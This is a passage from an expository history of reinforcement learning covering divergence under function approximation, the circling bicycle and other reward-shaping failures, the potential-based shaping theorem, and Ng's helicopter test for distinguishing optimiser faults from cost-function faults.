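Estimates can also stay finite without settling. Geoffrey Gordon of Carnegie Mellon described this in a 1996 internal report on "chattering" in sarsa. A learner collects data with its current policy, and the data change the estimates, which change the policy.

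Suppose a robot chooses between two doors. The left door leads nowhere and is worth 0. The right door leads to a lobby, where the next step earns 1, so the lobby is worth 1 and the right door 0.9. For simplicity, let the estimate for the right door stay at 0.9, and let a single parameter w be the estimate for both the left door and the lobby. When w is above 0.9, the robot goes left, earns nothing, and w falls. When w is below 0.9, the robot goes right, earns 1 from the lobby, and w rises. The robot keeps switching between a good policy and a worthless one. Unlike the formula in the two-state example, this one cannot represent the correct values of both the left door and the lobby.

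Gordon explained the general case in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*. The estimates would converge under any fixed policy, but each policy leads to different values, and the learner switches policies before the estimates reach them. He proved that the parameters of a linear formula stay within a bounded region provided the policy changes only between episodes, so that version of sarsa cannot diverge. Gordon admitted that the region may be too large to guarantee a useful estimate.

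He had taken a different approach a year before the internal report. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* proves convergence for a class of approximators that includes averaging the values of the nearest stored states. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so it cannot magnify errors as Boyan and Moore's quadratic did. To get this guarantee, a designer must choose from a restricted set of formulas that excludes ordinary neural networks.

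### The deadly triad in deep networks

Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook popularised the term "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning behind these divergences. Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data produced by another policy or by another way of choosing states.

In the two-state example, removing any one of the three stops the growth. If the algorithm uses the actual return of zero as its target, each update multiplies w by 0.9. If each state has its own table entry, the first estimate moves to 0.9 times the second and stops there. The algorithm never updates the second, so it may be wrong, but neither estimate grows. If the algorithm updates both states in the order of a real run, w shrinks as shown earlier.

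Deep Q-networks (DQN) combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, yet they learned to play Atari games at a human level. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt and colleagues investigated why. They varied the strength of each ingredient, for example by counting several real rewards before bootstrapping or by changing the size of the network. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100. Estimates rose above 100 in many runs but did not grow without limit, and they exceeded it less often when more real rewards were counted before bootstrapping. Learning in deep networks can therefore go wrong without the unlimited growth seen in the textbook examples. It also had other problems, such as results that varied with the random seed.

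DQN also uses a target network, a copy of the parameters that supplies the targets and stays fixed between refreshes. In the two-state example, this alone doesn't stop w from growing. With the copy fixed at w₀, w moves towards 1.8w₀, and each refresh repeats this from a higher value. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved convergence for several linear algorithms, including a form of Q-learning, by combining a modified target network with a penalty on large parameters. In the example, a penalty of ηw² changes the resting point to 1.8w₀/(1 + η), so w shrinks from one refresh to the next if η is above 0.8. In general, the penalty also moves the final estimates away from the solution the algorithm would have without it.

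Even a formula that can represent the true values exactly may not solve the problem. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) gives an example with such a formula, a linear one, in which the equation that Q-learning tries to solve has two solutions when the learner follows its own best estimates. In a one-parameter example where the training policy ignores the current estimates, the equation may have no solution or several, and the algorithm is unstable either way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still warns readers against assuming that the guarantees for tables carry over to neural networks.

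### A fault in the algorithm

The researchers of the 1990s looked for the cause in the learning rule, the formula or the choice of states, and none of them suggested that the reward described the wrong task. Boyan and Moore had good reason not to, because they had divided the square into a 100-by-100 grid and used a table to compute the true cost from each cell, which showed that a much better policy existed under the same costs.

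The tasks also left little room for a wrong reward, because the costs defined the problem. In the car-on-the-hill task, the only aim was to reach the top at low cost. In a benchmark of this kind, none of the error comes from the reward, by construction, so it isolates failures of the optimiser but can't test whether a reward is well specified.

Even so, some of the proposed remedies would have changed what the learner was maximising. Thrun and Schwartz's five suggestions included replacing discounting with a fixed cost per step and adding "pseudo-costs" to actions to offset the expected overestimation. Their bounds also gave designers a reason to lower γ, which makes distant rewards count for less. A pseudo-cost of 0.067 per step might suit the five-action robot with its errors of up to 0.1. But if an engineer later installed a more accurate network and kept the pseudo-cost, a thirty-step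 route to a goal worth 1 would incur about 2 in pseudo-costs, and the robot would do better to stay where it was.

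## A bicycle that rode in circles, and the theorem that followed (1998–1999)

The benchmarks of the mid-1990s came with predefined cost functions, so researchers worked only on the algorithm. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, chose a task whose reward they had to write themselves. At the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, they trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Their first reward for the second stage made the bicycle ride in circles. A theorem published a year later showed that one kind of added reward cannot cause this in any task.

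### Learning to stay upright

Five numbers described the state of the bicycle: the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the frame's tilt. At each step the program chose one of nine actions, each combining a torque on the handlebars with a sideways shift of the rider's weight. The reward was −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. In *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv counted the task as solved once the program had kept its balance for 1,000 seconds, a ride of 2.8 kilometres.

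Many small movements lead up to a fall, and the reward does not show which of them caused it. The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), therefore gives each choice of an action in a state an eligibility trace, a number that shrinks at every later step. When a reward arrives, the algorithm corrects the value of each choice in proportion to its trace. Randløv used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, which multiply a trace by 0.94 per step, so a choice made eleven steps before the last one is corrected about half as much. She kept the values in a table, which avoided the runaway growth that function approximation can cause.

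Randløv (1998) reported in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that the program needed about 500 falls to learn to balance, averaged over 40 learners. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was seven metres. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but made balancing harder.

This reward was easier to learn from than Matarić's reward for deliveries. A beginner on a bicycle falls almost at once, so every early attempt ends with a reward the program can use. Randløv later roughly halved the learning time without changing the reward, by adding a second set of values that recorded which action tended to follow which. The program could then form habits, such as a series of movements for recovering from a wobble.

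### Riding towards the goal

A program that cannot yet balance a bicycle is often penalised for falling, but it never reaches a distant goal and so never receives the reward for getting there. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used shaping. Klassen quotes their account of the first attempt in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The program received a reward for riding closer to the goal but no penalty for riding away, and the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They explained that their reward function rewarded this behaviour.

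Suppose the bicycle earns 1 for each metre of progress towards a distant goal. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer during one half of the lap and 60 metres farther away during the other. Each lap earns 60 if only the approach counts, but nothing if riding away is penalised at the same rate. Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation thus implies that penalising riding away would fix the problem. They went on to solve the combined task of balancing and riding to the goal. Randløv's *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000) changes the simulated physics instead of the reward to help the learner.

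Their explanation shows that circling earned a net reward, but not that it earned the most. A bicycle that rides straight at the goal for 188 metres, the length of one lap of that circle, earns 188, about three times as much as the lap. The circling bicycle's total catches up only after the straight one has reached the goal and stopped earning. If the goal is one kilometre away, the circling bicycle needs about 3.1 kilometres to catch up, or nineteen minutes at its speed. If the discount was 0.99 per step, as in the balancing task, a reward 500 steps ahead counted for less than 1% of its value, so the program could hardly have taken the later laps into account.

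The circling may have been partly an optimiser failure. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, by Cook, notes that the reinforcement learner still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides. If the program could not ride straight, circling may have been the best it could find, even though the reward should have favoured the straight route. The missing penalty still mattered, because it let a program that could only ride in curves keep collecting reward without getting anywhere.

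### The player that vibrated beside the ball

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, report a similar case from David Andre and Astro Teller, who were training a program to play simulated soccer and rewarded it for touching the ball. The program learned to vibrate beside the ball, touching it as often as possible.

Andre and Teller's own paper on their soccer team, *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), does not mention a vibrating player. The team entered the RoboCup simulator competition in 1998. Andre and Teller used genetic programming rather than reinforcement learning. Genetic programming scores whole programs and breeds new ones from them by recombination and mutation. A beginner would have learned too little from a score based only on goals or wins, so they listed six achievements to reward. From least to most important, these were getting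 near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the opponents' half, moving about at all, scoring, and winning.

Andre and Teller scaled the list so that each achievement outweighed all the less important ones combined. Nearness to the ball counted in thousandths of a point, kicking in hundredths and goals in whole points. A player that vibrated would soon reach the maximum kicking score, and a single goal would be worth more than any number of touches. But until a team could score, such a player would still have received a higher rating than one that never reached the ball. The published paper does not show whether Andre and Teller designed the list in response to the vibrating player, so the story depends on the report by Ng and colleagues.

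The ceiling limits how much a player can gain from a shaping reward, whereas the penalty for riding away from the goal cancels the reward the bicycle gained by riding towards it. Ng and colleagues generalised this second method.

### Forward and back on a chain

Klassen reduces the bicycle's loop to a row of four states leading to a goal. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step to speed up learning.

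| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for going forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Bonus of 3 for going forward, charge of 3 for going back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the bonus alone, the learner gains 1 every two steps and can repeat this forever. It can still reach the goal afterwards, so without discounting, going round once more before finishing always increases its total reward. The penalty in the last row brings the reward for each loop back to −2, as it was before shaping.

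Discounting can hide the fault. Under the bonus, going straight from the first state to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth about 103 and looping for ever only about 51, so the best policy still goes to the goal. Looping becomes better only when γ exceeds about 0.995. A designer could test the bonus at 0.99 and see nothing wrong, then raise γ to give more weight to distant rewards and get a policy that never reaches the goal.

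### Rewarding changes in potential

The charge works because it makes the shaping reward depend only on where a step begins and ends. Each state has a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be thought of as the height of the ground. In the chain, the four states have heights of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The learner gains reward for climbing and loses the same amount for descending, so it gains no shaping reward overall from a walk that returns to its starting point.

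With discounting, the height after the step needs a factor of γ:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that adding an F of this form to the original reward R does not change which policies are optimal. The potential can be any function of the state, even a badly chosen one.

The robot in the corridor shows the effect of the discount. It could earn more by standing on the mat for ever than by going through the door, because each step that ended on the mat earned 0.2. Suppose the designer instead gives the mat a potential of 0.2 and everything else a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. Stepping onto the mat then earns 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, each step spent staying there earns −0.02, and leaving earns −0.2. Walking straight through the door returns 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.81 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.81, and standing on the mat for ever returns 0.162 − 0.02 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0. Both returns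 are the same as before shaping.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof uses the values of actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return the learner can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

where the average, 𝔼, covers the possible next states s′. The equation splits the return into the next reward and the best that can follow it.

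Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, the second time inside the maximum. This is allowed because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

The middle terms are F. Write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and the equation becomes

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + F + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big]$$

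This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaped reward. With finitely many states and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the best returns in the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action that was best before is still best.

Klassen points out that the same subtraction works for any fixed policy, not only the optimal one. If a policy falls 5 short of the best return in the shaped task, it also falls 5 short in the original. This matters because learning algorithms usually stop at a policy that is good but not optimal.

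### What a designer who knows the task can add

Ng and colleagues also showed that the form is necessary, in a limited sense. Any added reward without this form makes a bad policy optimal in at least one task, but it may be harmless in others. The one-sided bonus in the chain, for example, is not a difference of potentials but was harmless at γ = 0.99.

Without discounting, bonuses that do not cancel around a loop will mislead the learner in some task. If they add up to 1, the loop is still unattractive in a task that penalises each lap by 2, but in a task that penalises each lap by 0.5, the learner gains 0.5 per lap and may never do anything else. If the bonuses add up to −1, they can discourage a loop that the designer wants, such as a patrol with a reward of 0.5 per round. A designer who does not know the task's rewards and penalties in advance can rule out both problems only by making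 the bonuses cancel around every loop.

A designer who knows the task can change the reward in more ways without changing the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all such changes for a given task. But to use them with a complicated robot, the designer would have to know in advance much of what the robot is supposed to learn.

### Choosing a potential in a grid world

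The theorem holds for any potential, but Ng and colleagues also proposed ways to choose a useful one. In their tests, as Klassen describes them, a learner crossed a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of −1 for each step and no discounting. At each step it tried to move in one of four directions, which succeeded with probability 0.8. Otherwise it moved in a random direction.

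An attempt to move towards the goal therefore brought the learner about 0.8 squares closer on average. Ng and colleagues used this to estimate the cost of getting home:

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8}$$

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. One square of progress raises this potential by 1.25. At 0.8 squares per attempt, the average gain is 1, which cancels the cost of the step. Good moves thus earn about zero on average and bad ones lose, so the learner can tell them apart long before it first reaches the goal. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with one half its size and with no shaping at all.

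Their second grid had four numbered flags, which the learner had to collect in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal would have been misleading, because the next flag might lie in the other direction. The potential depended instead on how many flags the learner had collected, and each flag raised it by a fifth of the estimated length of the journey. A learner cannot collect the same flag twice, so it has no loop to exploit. They also tried a more finely tuned estimate. Klassen concludes from the paper that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

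Matarić's homing estimator was close to this form. In an undiscounted task, it would have been a difference of potentials if it had rewarded movement towards home in proportion to the distance covered and penalised movement away at the same rate.

### Shaping as a first guess

Four years later, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same effect without adding any reward. A tabular learner that trains on R alone, but starts the values of all actions in state s at Φ(s), is equivalent to one that trains on R + F and starts every value at 0.

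Suppose both learners take the same step from s to s′. The first learner's estimates are zero, so the gap between its target and its estimate is just its reward, R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second has a target of R + γΦ(s′) and an estimate of Φ(s), so its gap is the same and both make the same correction. The argument repeats at every later step. Their values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in that state, so they rank the actions identically. Wiewiora proved that the two behave identically under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

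A potential is therefore a first guess at the values of states. The ideal guess would be the true optimal values, which would leave nothing to learn except which actions match them. The learner has to correct a bad guess through experience. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the corridor with a glass wall, a potential based on distance to the door would still draw an untrained learner to the glass. The theorem guarantees that heading for the glass is not the best policy in the shaped task if it was not the best before, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the gap in the wall.

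The potential doesn't help algorithms that use only the total return of each attempt. If an attempt ends at a potential of zero or never ends, its shaping rewards add up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever happens in between. Shaping therefore changes every total by the same amount, and attempts that would all earn nothing without shaping remain indistinguishable.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that even an ideal potential can fail if the learner's initial values do not suit it. They gave a Q-learner the true optimal values as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid. Every optimal action then received a shaped reward of zero, and every other action a negative one. When the initial values were all 1 or all −1, learning did not converge within 100,000 steps.

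If the learner's value estimates start at 1, even the optimal action earns less than its estimate when first tried, so the learner has to try every action, perhaps several times. If they start at −1, a poor action that earns −0.1 exceeds its estimate, and the learner keeps repeating it. Starting at 0 worked much better, but the learner still could not distinguish an optimal action from an untried one. A slightly pessimistic starting value solved this problem.

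### A reward that was wrong from the start

Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under the original reward, even if they are not what the designer wanted. Suppose the bicycle's original reward contained only the −1 for a fall. Every policy that never falls would be optimal, including one that circles forever. Adding a potential based on distance to the goal would stop the circles from earning anything, but it would not make riding to the goal better than circling. The designer has to add a reward for reaching the goal to R itself. Müller and Kudenko make this point for goal-seeking tasks in general.

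This kind of shaping can reduce the optimiser term of the two-part shortfall but does not change the reward term. That is an advantage when the original reward is right. When the reward is missing something, the designer needs an addition that changes the optimal policy, such as Matarić's reward for waking up at home.

### Where an episode ends

The potential also has to be zero wherever an episode can end. During an episode, each step removes the potential of the state it leaves. No step leaves the final state, so the learner keeps that state's potential.

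Suppose a robot can reach a door in ten steps. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the door gives 15, for a total of 5. A stairwell beside the door is only three steps from the start, and falling into it ends the episode with a total of −3. The designer uses closeness to the door as the potential, which is zero at the start, and sets it to zero at the door but leaves it at 9 in the stairwell. Reaching the door still earns 5, but falling into the stairwell now earns −3 + 9 = 6, so the best policy is to fall into the stairwell. Setting the potential to zero there too restores the original totals.

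Many training programs also cut off an episode after a fixed number of steps. Müller and Kudenko note that the potential must be zero at the cut-off too, or the learner keeps leftover shaping reward that can change the optimal policy. In the chain, the goal's potential of 9 caused no trouble only because every completed attempt ended there and received the same extra 9.

### Tests on robots and deep networks

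Most early tests of potential-based rewards used grids and other small problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tried them on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to run at a commanded speed. They kept the arms fixed and trained a neural network to control the ten leg joints. The original reward covered speed and turning, and penalised jerky movements and falls, among other things. They added rewards for an upright body, a suitable height and symmetrical legs, first in the ordinary form and then as potentials.

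The potentials sped up learning only slightly, unlike in many earlier studies on simpler problems. Their main advantage was that they were easier to tune, because the results depended much less on the size of the added rewards.

The weights show why this is plausible. In the ordinary form, a perfectly upright robot earned 5 at each control step, whether or not it was running, while matching the commanded speed earned at most 10. If a designer multiplied the posture reward by ten, standing upright would earn 50 per step and could outweigh running. In the potential form, the robot earned reward only when its posture improved and lost that reward when its posture got worse. With the weight that Jeon and colleagues used, these gains and losses could never add up to more than 1, however long the robot stayed upright.

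To get stable learning, however, Jeon and colleagues had to leave the factor γ out of the shaping reward, although the learning algorithm still discounted at 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. A robot that steps into a state of potential 1 and back out gains 1 and then loses a discounted 0.99, so the loop is profitable again, though by only 0.01 per round trip.

Müller and Kudenko show that keeping the discount factor γ in the shaping reward can penalise progress. If a state has a positive potential Φ, the next state's potential must be higher by more than Φ(1 − γ)/γ before the shaping reward becomes positive. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, that is about 0.5, so a robot that raises its potential by only 0.1 is penalised for moving in the right direction. The optimal policy is unaffected because later rewards make up for the penalty, but an agent that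 has just started learning receives the penalty first. With negative potentials, small steps backwards can earn a reward.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the whole potential by a constant. When the values are stored in a table, a designer can choose better initial ones, as Wiewiora's result suggests, but the initial outputs of a deep network are harder to control. If the original reward is zero before the goal and the initial values are all 1, lowering the potential by 1 has the same effect as starting the values at 0. They tested the shift on grids and two standard control problems, including the car on the hill, and applied it to deep reinforcement learning.

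The shift cannot apply where an episode ends, since the potential must stay at zero there. The final step then gets a large bonus or penalty unrelated to whether the learner has succeeded. Early in training, this can lead the learner to end episodes anywhere it can, or to avoid ending them even at the goal. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable when episodes are short or when it matters which end state the learner reaches.

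Newer learning algorithms eventually solved the bicycle task without any shaping reward. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes two papers, published about twenty years after Randløv and Alstrøm's, that applied such algorithms to mostly the same bicycle model. A single learner steered the bicycle to its target without falling over. The task had not required the reward that sent the first bicycle in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm had added it to help a weaker optimiser.

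## A test for telling the two failures apart: the Stanford helicopter (2000–2008)

It remained unclear how much the reward was to blame for the circling bicycle, and Randløv and Alstrøm had no skilled rider whose return they could compare with the program's. Andrew Ng, who had worked on the theorem about potentials, later taught programs to fly a helicopter and could compare them with an expert pilot who could fly the same machine. He and his students used the pilot's flights to decide whether to repair the simulator, the reward or the learning algorithm.

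### A simulator built from recorded flights

The helicopter was a Yamaha R-50, 3.6 metres long and worth about $70,000. *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes a program that received twelve numbers fifty times a second, covering the helicopter's position, its orientation and how fast each was changing. The program output four control settings, two that tilted the plane of the main rotor and two that set the pitch of the main and tail rotor blades. These controls interact because the tail rotor, which stops the body from spinning, also pushes the helicopter sideways, so the helicopter has to lean slightly to hover in one place.

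An earlier attempt to fly this helicopter with a learning algorithm had worked in simulation but not in the air. Crashes were dangerous and expensive, so the team built its own simulator carefully. The team recorded a pilot flying the helicopter, fitted a model to 339 seconds of the recording and tested it on another 140 seconds. The model used locally weighted regression, one of the methods Boyan and Moore had tried, to predict the next state from the current state and controls, and it added random noise. The team hard-coded some known relationships, such as the effect of gravity.

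Because small modelling errors accumulate, the team also ran the model over longer stretches and checked that the helicopter's recorded flight rarely strayed outside the range expected from the noise.

### The cost of a bad hover

Ng and colleagues wrote the reward for hovering by hand, as a cost with a minus sign:

$$R = -\big[\alpha_x(x-x^*)^2+\alpha_y(y-y^*)^2+\alpha_z(z-z^*)^2+\alpha_{\dot x}\dot x^2+\alpha_{\dot y}\dot y^2+\alpha_{\dot z}\dot z^2+\alpha_\omega(\omega-\omega^*)^2\big]$$

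Here x, y and z give the position, the dotted letters give the velocities, ω is the heading, and a star marks a desired value. The team chose the weights α so that all the terms would be roughly similar in size. A further penalty on the squares of the four control settings encouraged small, smooth movements.

The reward also included a penalty of 50,000 for a "crash", defined as a numerical breakdown in the simulator's regression. This happens when the recorded flights contain too little data near the current state. The penalty therefore discouraged policies from entering states where the simulator's predictions were unreliable, which gave some protection against policies that exploit its errors. It also made optimisation harder, because the reward jumped abruptly at the edge of the data and the estimated slopes became less stable.

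The policy was a small neural network. The team decided which measurements could influence which control, and the learning algorithm set the strength of each connection. The algorithm scored each policy by its average return over simulated flights, but noise in the simulations made these scores unreliable. For example, using invented numbers, if a small change raises a policy's true average return from 98 to 100 but luck moves each estimate by up to 10 in either direction, the search will often reject the change. The team failed to learn any reasonable controller with this method.

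The team's solution was PEGASUS, a method Ng and Michael Jordan had published in 2000. PEGASUS draws the random numbers in advance and reuses them for every policy, as though all the policies flew through the same gusts. The estimated return then depends only on the policy, so ordinary hill climbing can improve it. Using 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds each, the team overcame an optimiser failure without changing the reward.

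On its first real flight, the learned policy kept the helicopter stable. It also hovered more steadily than a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed to fly the R-50.

### A lag that was not an error

The team next chose three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a competition for radio-controlled helicopters. In one, the helicopter flies backwards around an upright triangle and stops twice to turn on the spot. The team made a hovering controller follow such a path by moving the hover target along it.

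The simplest reward would have kept the hovering penalty and measured the error from the moving target. Ng and colleagues rejected it because a helicopter that chases a target always lags behind. If it flies exactly along the line but trails by two metres, it incurs a penalty of 4 at every step (with a weight of 1). The learning algorithm could reduce this penalty by making the helicopter fly more aggressively, perhaps with less accuracy in other directions. The team instead penalised the distance from the matching point on the path and added a potential-based reward for progress along it.

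The theorem on potentials implies that such a reward should not make progress optimal if standing still on the path was already optimal. Ng and colleagues do not explain how they treated the potential at the end of a simulated flight, where any remaining potential would have rewarded progress. Their policies also followed a moving target by design, so they were unlikely to stand still anyway.

Other faults required changes to the policy class. The helicopter responded faster to commands to climb than to commands to move sideways, so its diagonal climbs bowed outwards. The team delayed the vertical part of the target by an interval that the algorithm learned. It also added connections to the network, one of which let the policy correct the sideways drift that the tail rotor causes in large turns. After retraining, the policy flew all three manoeuvres fairly accurately.

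### Simulator, algorithm or cost function

Ng and colleagues had found the fault in the moving-target reward by thinking about it, but a team needs another method when a finished controller flies badly for no obvious reason. Ng described one in the lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, using a simplified cost J, the squared distance between the helicopter and its desired position.

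Suppose the controller flies much worse than the human pilot. If the simulator were accurate, the algorithm minimised J, and a low J meant good flying, the controller should fly well. At least one of these three assumptions must therefore be false. Ng's procedure for finding it is:

1. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the problem is in the simulator.
2. Otherwise, compare the costs. If the pilot's cost is lower than the controller's, the problem is in the learning algorithm, which has failed to minimise J.
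3. If the pilot's cost is equal or higher, although the pilot flies better, the problem is in the cost function.

The following numbers are invented. In both cases, the controller also flies badly in simulation.

| Pilot's cost | Controller's cost | How the controller flies | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | drifts away from the target | learning algorithm |
| 4 | 1 | stays close to the target but jerks constantly | cost function |

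In the second case, J measures only position, so the jerking doesn't increase it. Suppose the team adds a penalty for control movements that raises the pilot's cost by 1 and the controller's by 12. The pilot's flight now has the lower cost, 5 against 13, as the better flight should. The team can then retrain the controller on the new cost and repeat the comparison.

Ng taught the test in *MachineLearning-Lecture11* of Stanford's *CS229*, probably on Monday 29 October 2007. The recording labels the course "Fall, 2007", and the class seems to have met on Mondays and Wednesdays. In *MachineLearning Lecture12*, Ng mentioned that the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars held on Saturday 3 November, would take place that weekend. In Lecture 11 he briefly stated the case of the failed algorithm the wrong way round before giving the correct reasoning. He repeated the test correctly in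 *MachineLearning-Lecture19*, in early December.

The same comparison can be made between two algorithms, without a human. Ng's other example was a spam filter based on logistic regression, a standard classification method, which wrongly rejected 2% of legitimate email. A rival method, the support vector machine, let more spam through but rejected only 0.01% of legitimate email, which was a better compromise for users. A company might still prefer logistic regression because it runs faster. To diagnose the problem, an engineer can put the rival's parameters into the formula that logistic regression is meant to maximise. If they score higher than logistic regression's own parameters, the optimiser has not reached the maximum. If they score the same or lower, the formula does not capture what users want.

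Ng told the class that he very often saw people with a faulty objective "working harder and harder to fix the optimization algorithm". They would run more iterations or try more elaborate methods, which could not solve the problem. When a student asked what had been wrong with the helicopter, he answered that it changed all the time, but "quite often, it's actually the simulator". He was speaking from experience and gave no count of how often each fault occurred.

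### What the pilot's cost can prove

If the pilot's cost is lower, the algorithm failed to find a lower-cost way to fly. This does not show that the lowest-cost way to fly is a good one. For example, the corridor robot earns 0.2 for every step ending on the mat. A person who walks it straight through the door earns 0.99. Suppose a half-trained robot earns only 0.3. The comparison shows that the algorithm is at fault, so the designer improves it, and the robot learns to stand on the mat for ever and earn 1.80. The algorithm had failed, but the reward was also wrong.

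Repeating the comparison after training would reveal the faulty reward, because the robot would then get a higher return than the person despite doing worse. It would also have exposed the clumsy robot, whose return was 1.37 to the person's 0.99, even though it got through the door in only 85% of attempts and the person always succeeded.

If the pilot's cost is higher than the controller's, the cost function has wrongly ranked a better flight below a worse one, but the policy with the lowest cost might still fly well. In the invented example, the jerking controller had a cost of 1 and the pilot a cost of 4. A controller with a cost of 0.1 might hold the helicopter in position so well that it hardly needed to move the controls, and then a better optimiser would also solve the problem. The test does not find the policy with the lowest cost, so it cannot measure the reward term of the shortfall.

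The result also depends on where the team measures the costs. Suppose the controller's cost is 3 in simulation and 9 in the air, and the pilot's is 4 in the air. Comparing 9 with 4 suggests that the algorithm is at fault, while comparing 3 with 4 suggests that the cost function is. Yet the rise from 3 to 9 comes from the simulator's inaccuracy. If both flew in the simulator, the comparison would show more clearly whether the algorithm had minimised the cost there. Ng allowed the costs to be measured in either place, but said his team did not often ask the pilot to fly in simulation.

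The pilot may also fly in a way that the policy class does not allow. Without a connection for correcting sideways drift, the helicopter's network could not make a large turn as a pilot would, however strong its other connections were. The pilot's lower cost would then suggest that the algorithm was at fault, but searching longer would not help. Ng's use of "algorithm" covered some of these limits, since his suggested repairs included dividing the states more finely and choosing different features.

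Finally, the test needs someone who flies better than the program. Ng acknowledged that his team could use the test only because they had an exceptionally good pilot. It would not have helped them improve the 2003 hovering policy, because that policy already flew more steadily than the pilot in the comparison. The team also had to guess where the pilot was trying to hover. If the pilot holds perfectly still two metres from the assumed target, the position cost is 4, and the team may wrongly conclude that the cost function is at fault.

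A student raised another possibility, that the hardware might distort the commands on their way to the rotors. Ng had seen this on other robots and could not think of a good test for it. He presented the whole procedure as an example and told students they would often have to devise their own.

### Search errors and model errors

Researchers in machine translation had already drawn a similar distinction. A statistical translation system of the time scored English sentences by their estimated probability as translations of the foreign sentence, and searched for the one with the highest score. There were too many possible sentences to check them all. In 2001, Ulrich Germann and colleagues compared several search programs in *Fast Decoding and Optimal Decoding for Machine Translation*. They used "search error" for cases where a program missed the highest-scoring sentence, and "model error" for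 cases where that sentence was itself a poor translation.

One of their programs was slow but could find the highest-scoring sentence exactly, at least for short inputs. A researcher who has that sentence can measure search errors directly, then check whether the sentence is a good translation. The same input can produce both a search error and a highest-scoring sentence that is a bad translation. The helicopter team could not compute the best policy under its cost function, so it used the pilot's flying as a substitute.

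Ng (2018) later named the substitute the "Optimization Verification test" in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers. The test applies to any system that scores possible outputs and searches for the best one. His main example is a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". If the correct sentence scores higher than the recogniser's output, the search failed to find it; otherwise, the scoring is at fault.

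An engineer can repeat the test on every mistake the system makes and count the results. In Ng's example, 95% of mistakes come from the scoring and 5% from the search, so a perfect search would remove at most 5% of them. It could remove fewer. Suppose the wrong output scores 0.2, the correct sentence 0.3, and a third sentence, "I love machine yearning", 0.4. This mistake counts as a search failure because the correct sentence scores higher than the output, but a perfect search would find the third sentence, which is also wrong.

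In the guide, Ng also returns to the helicopter, which now has to land with its engine off. A crash might earn −1,000, while a safe landing earns a positive reward that depends on factors such as smoothness and accuracy. Ng again compares the pilot's reward with the algorithm's but leaves out the check on the simulator. The shorter test is easier to apply in other fields, but an engineer who trains a policy in simulation still needs to check the simulator.

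### Taking the reward from the pilot

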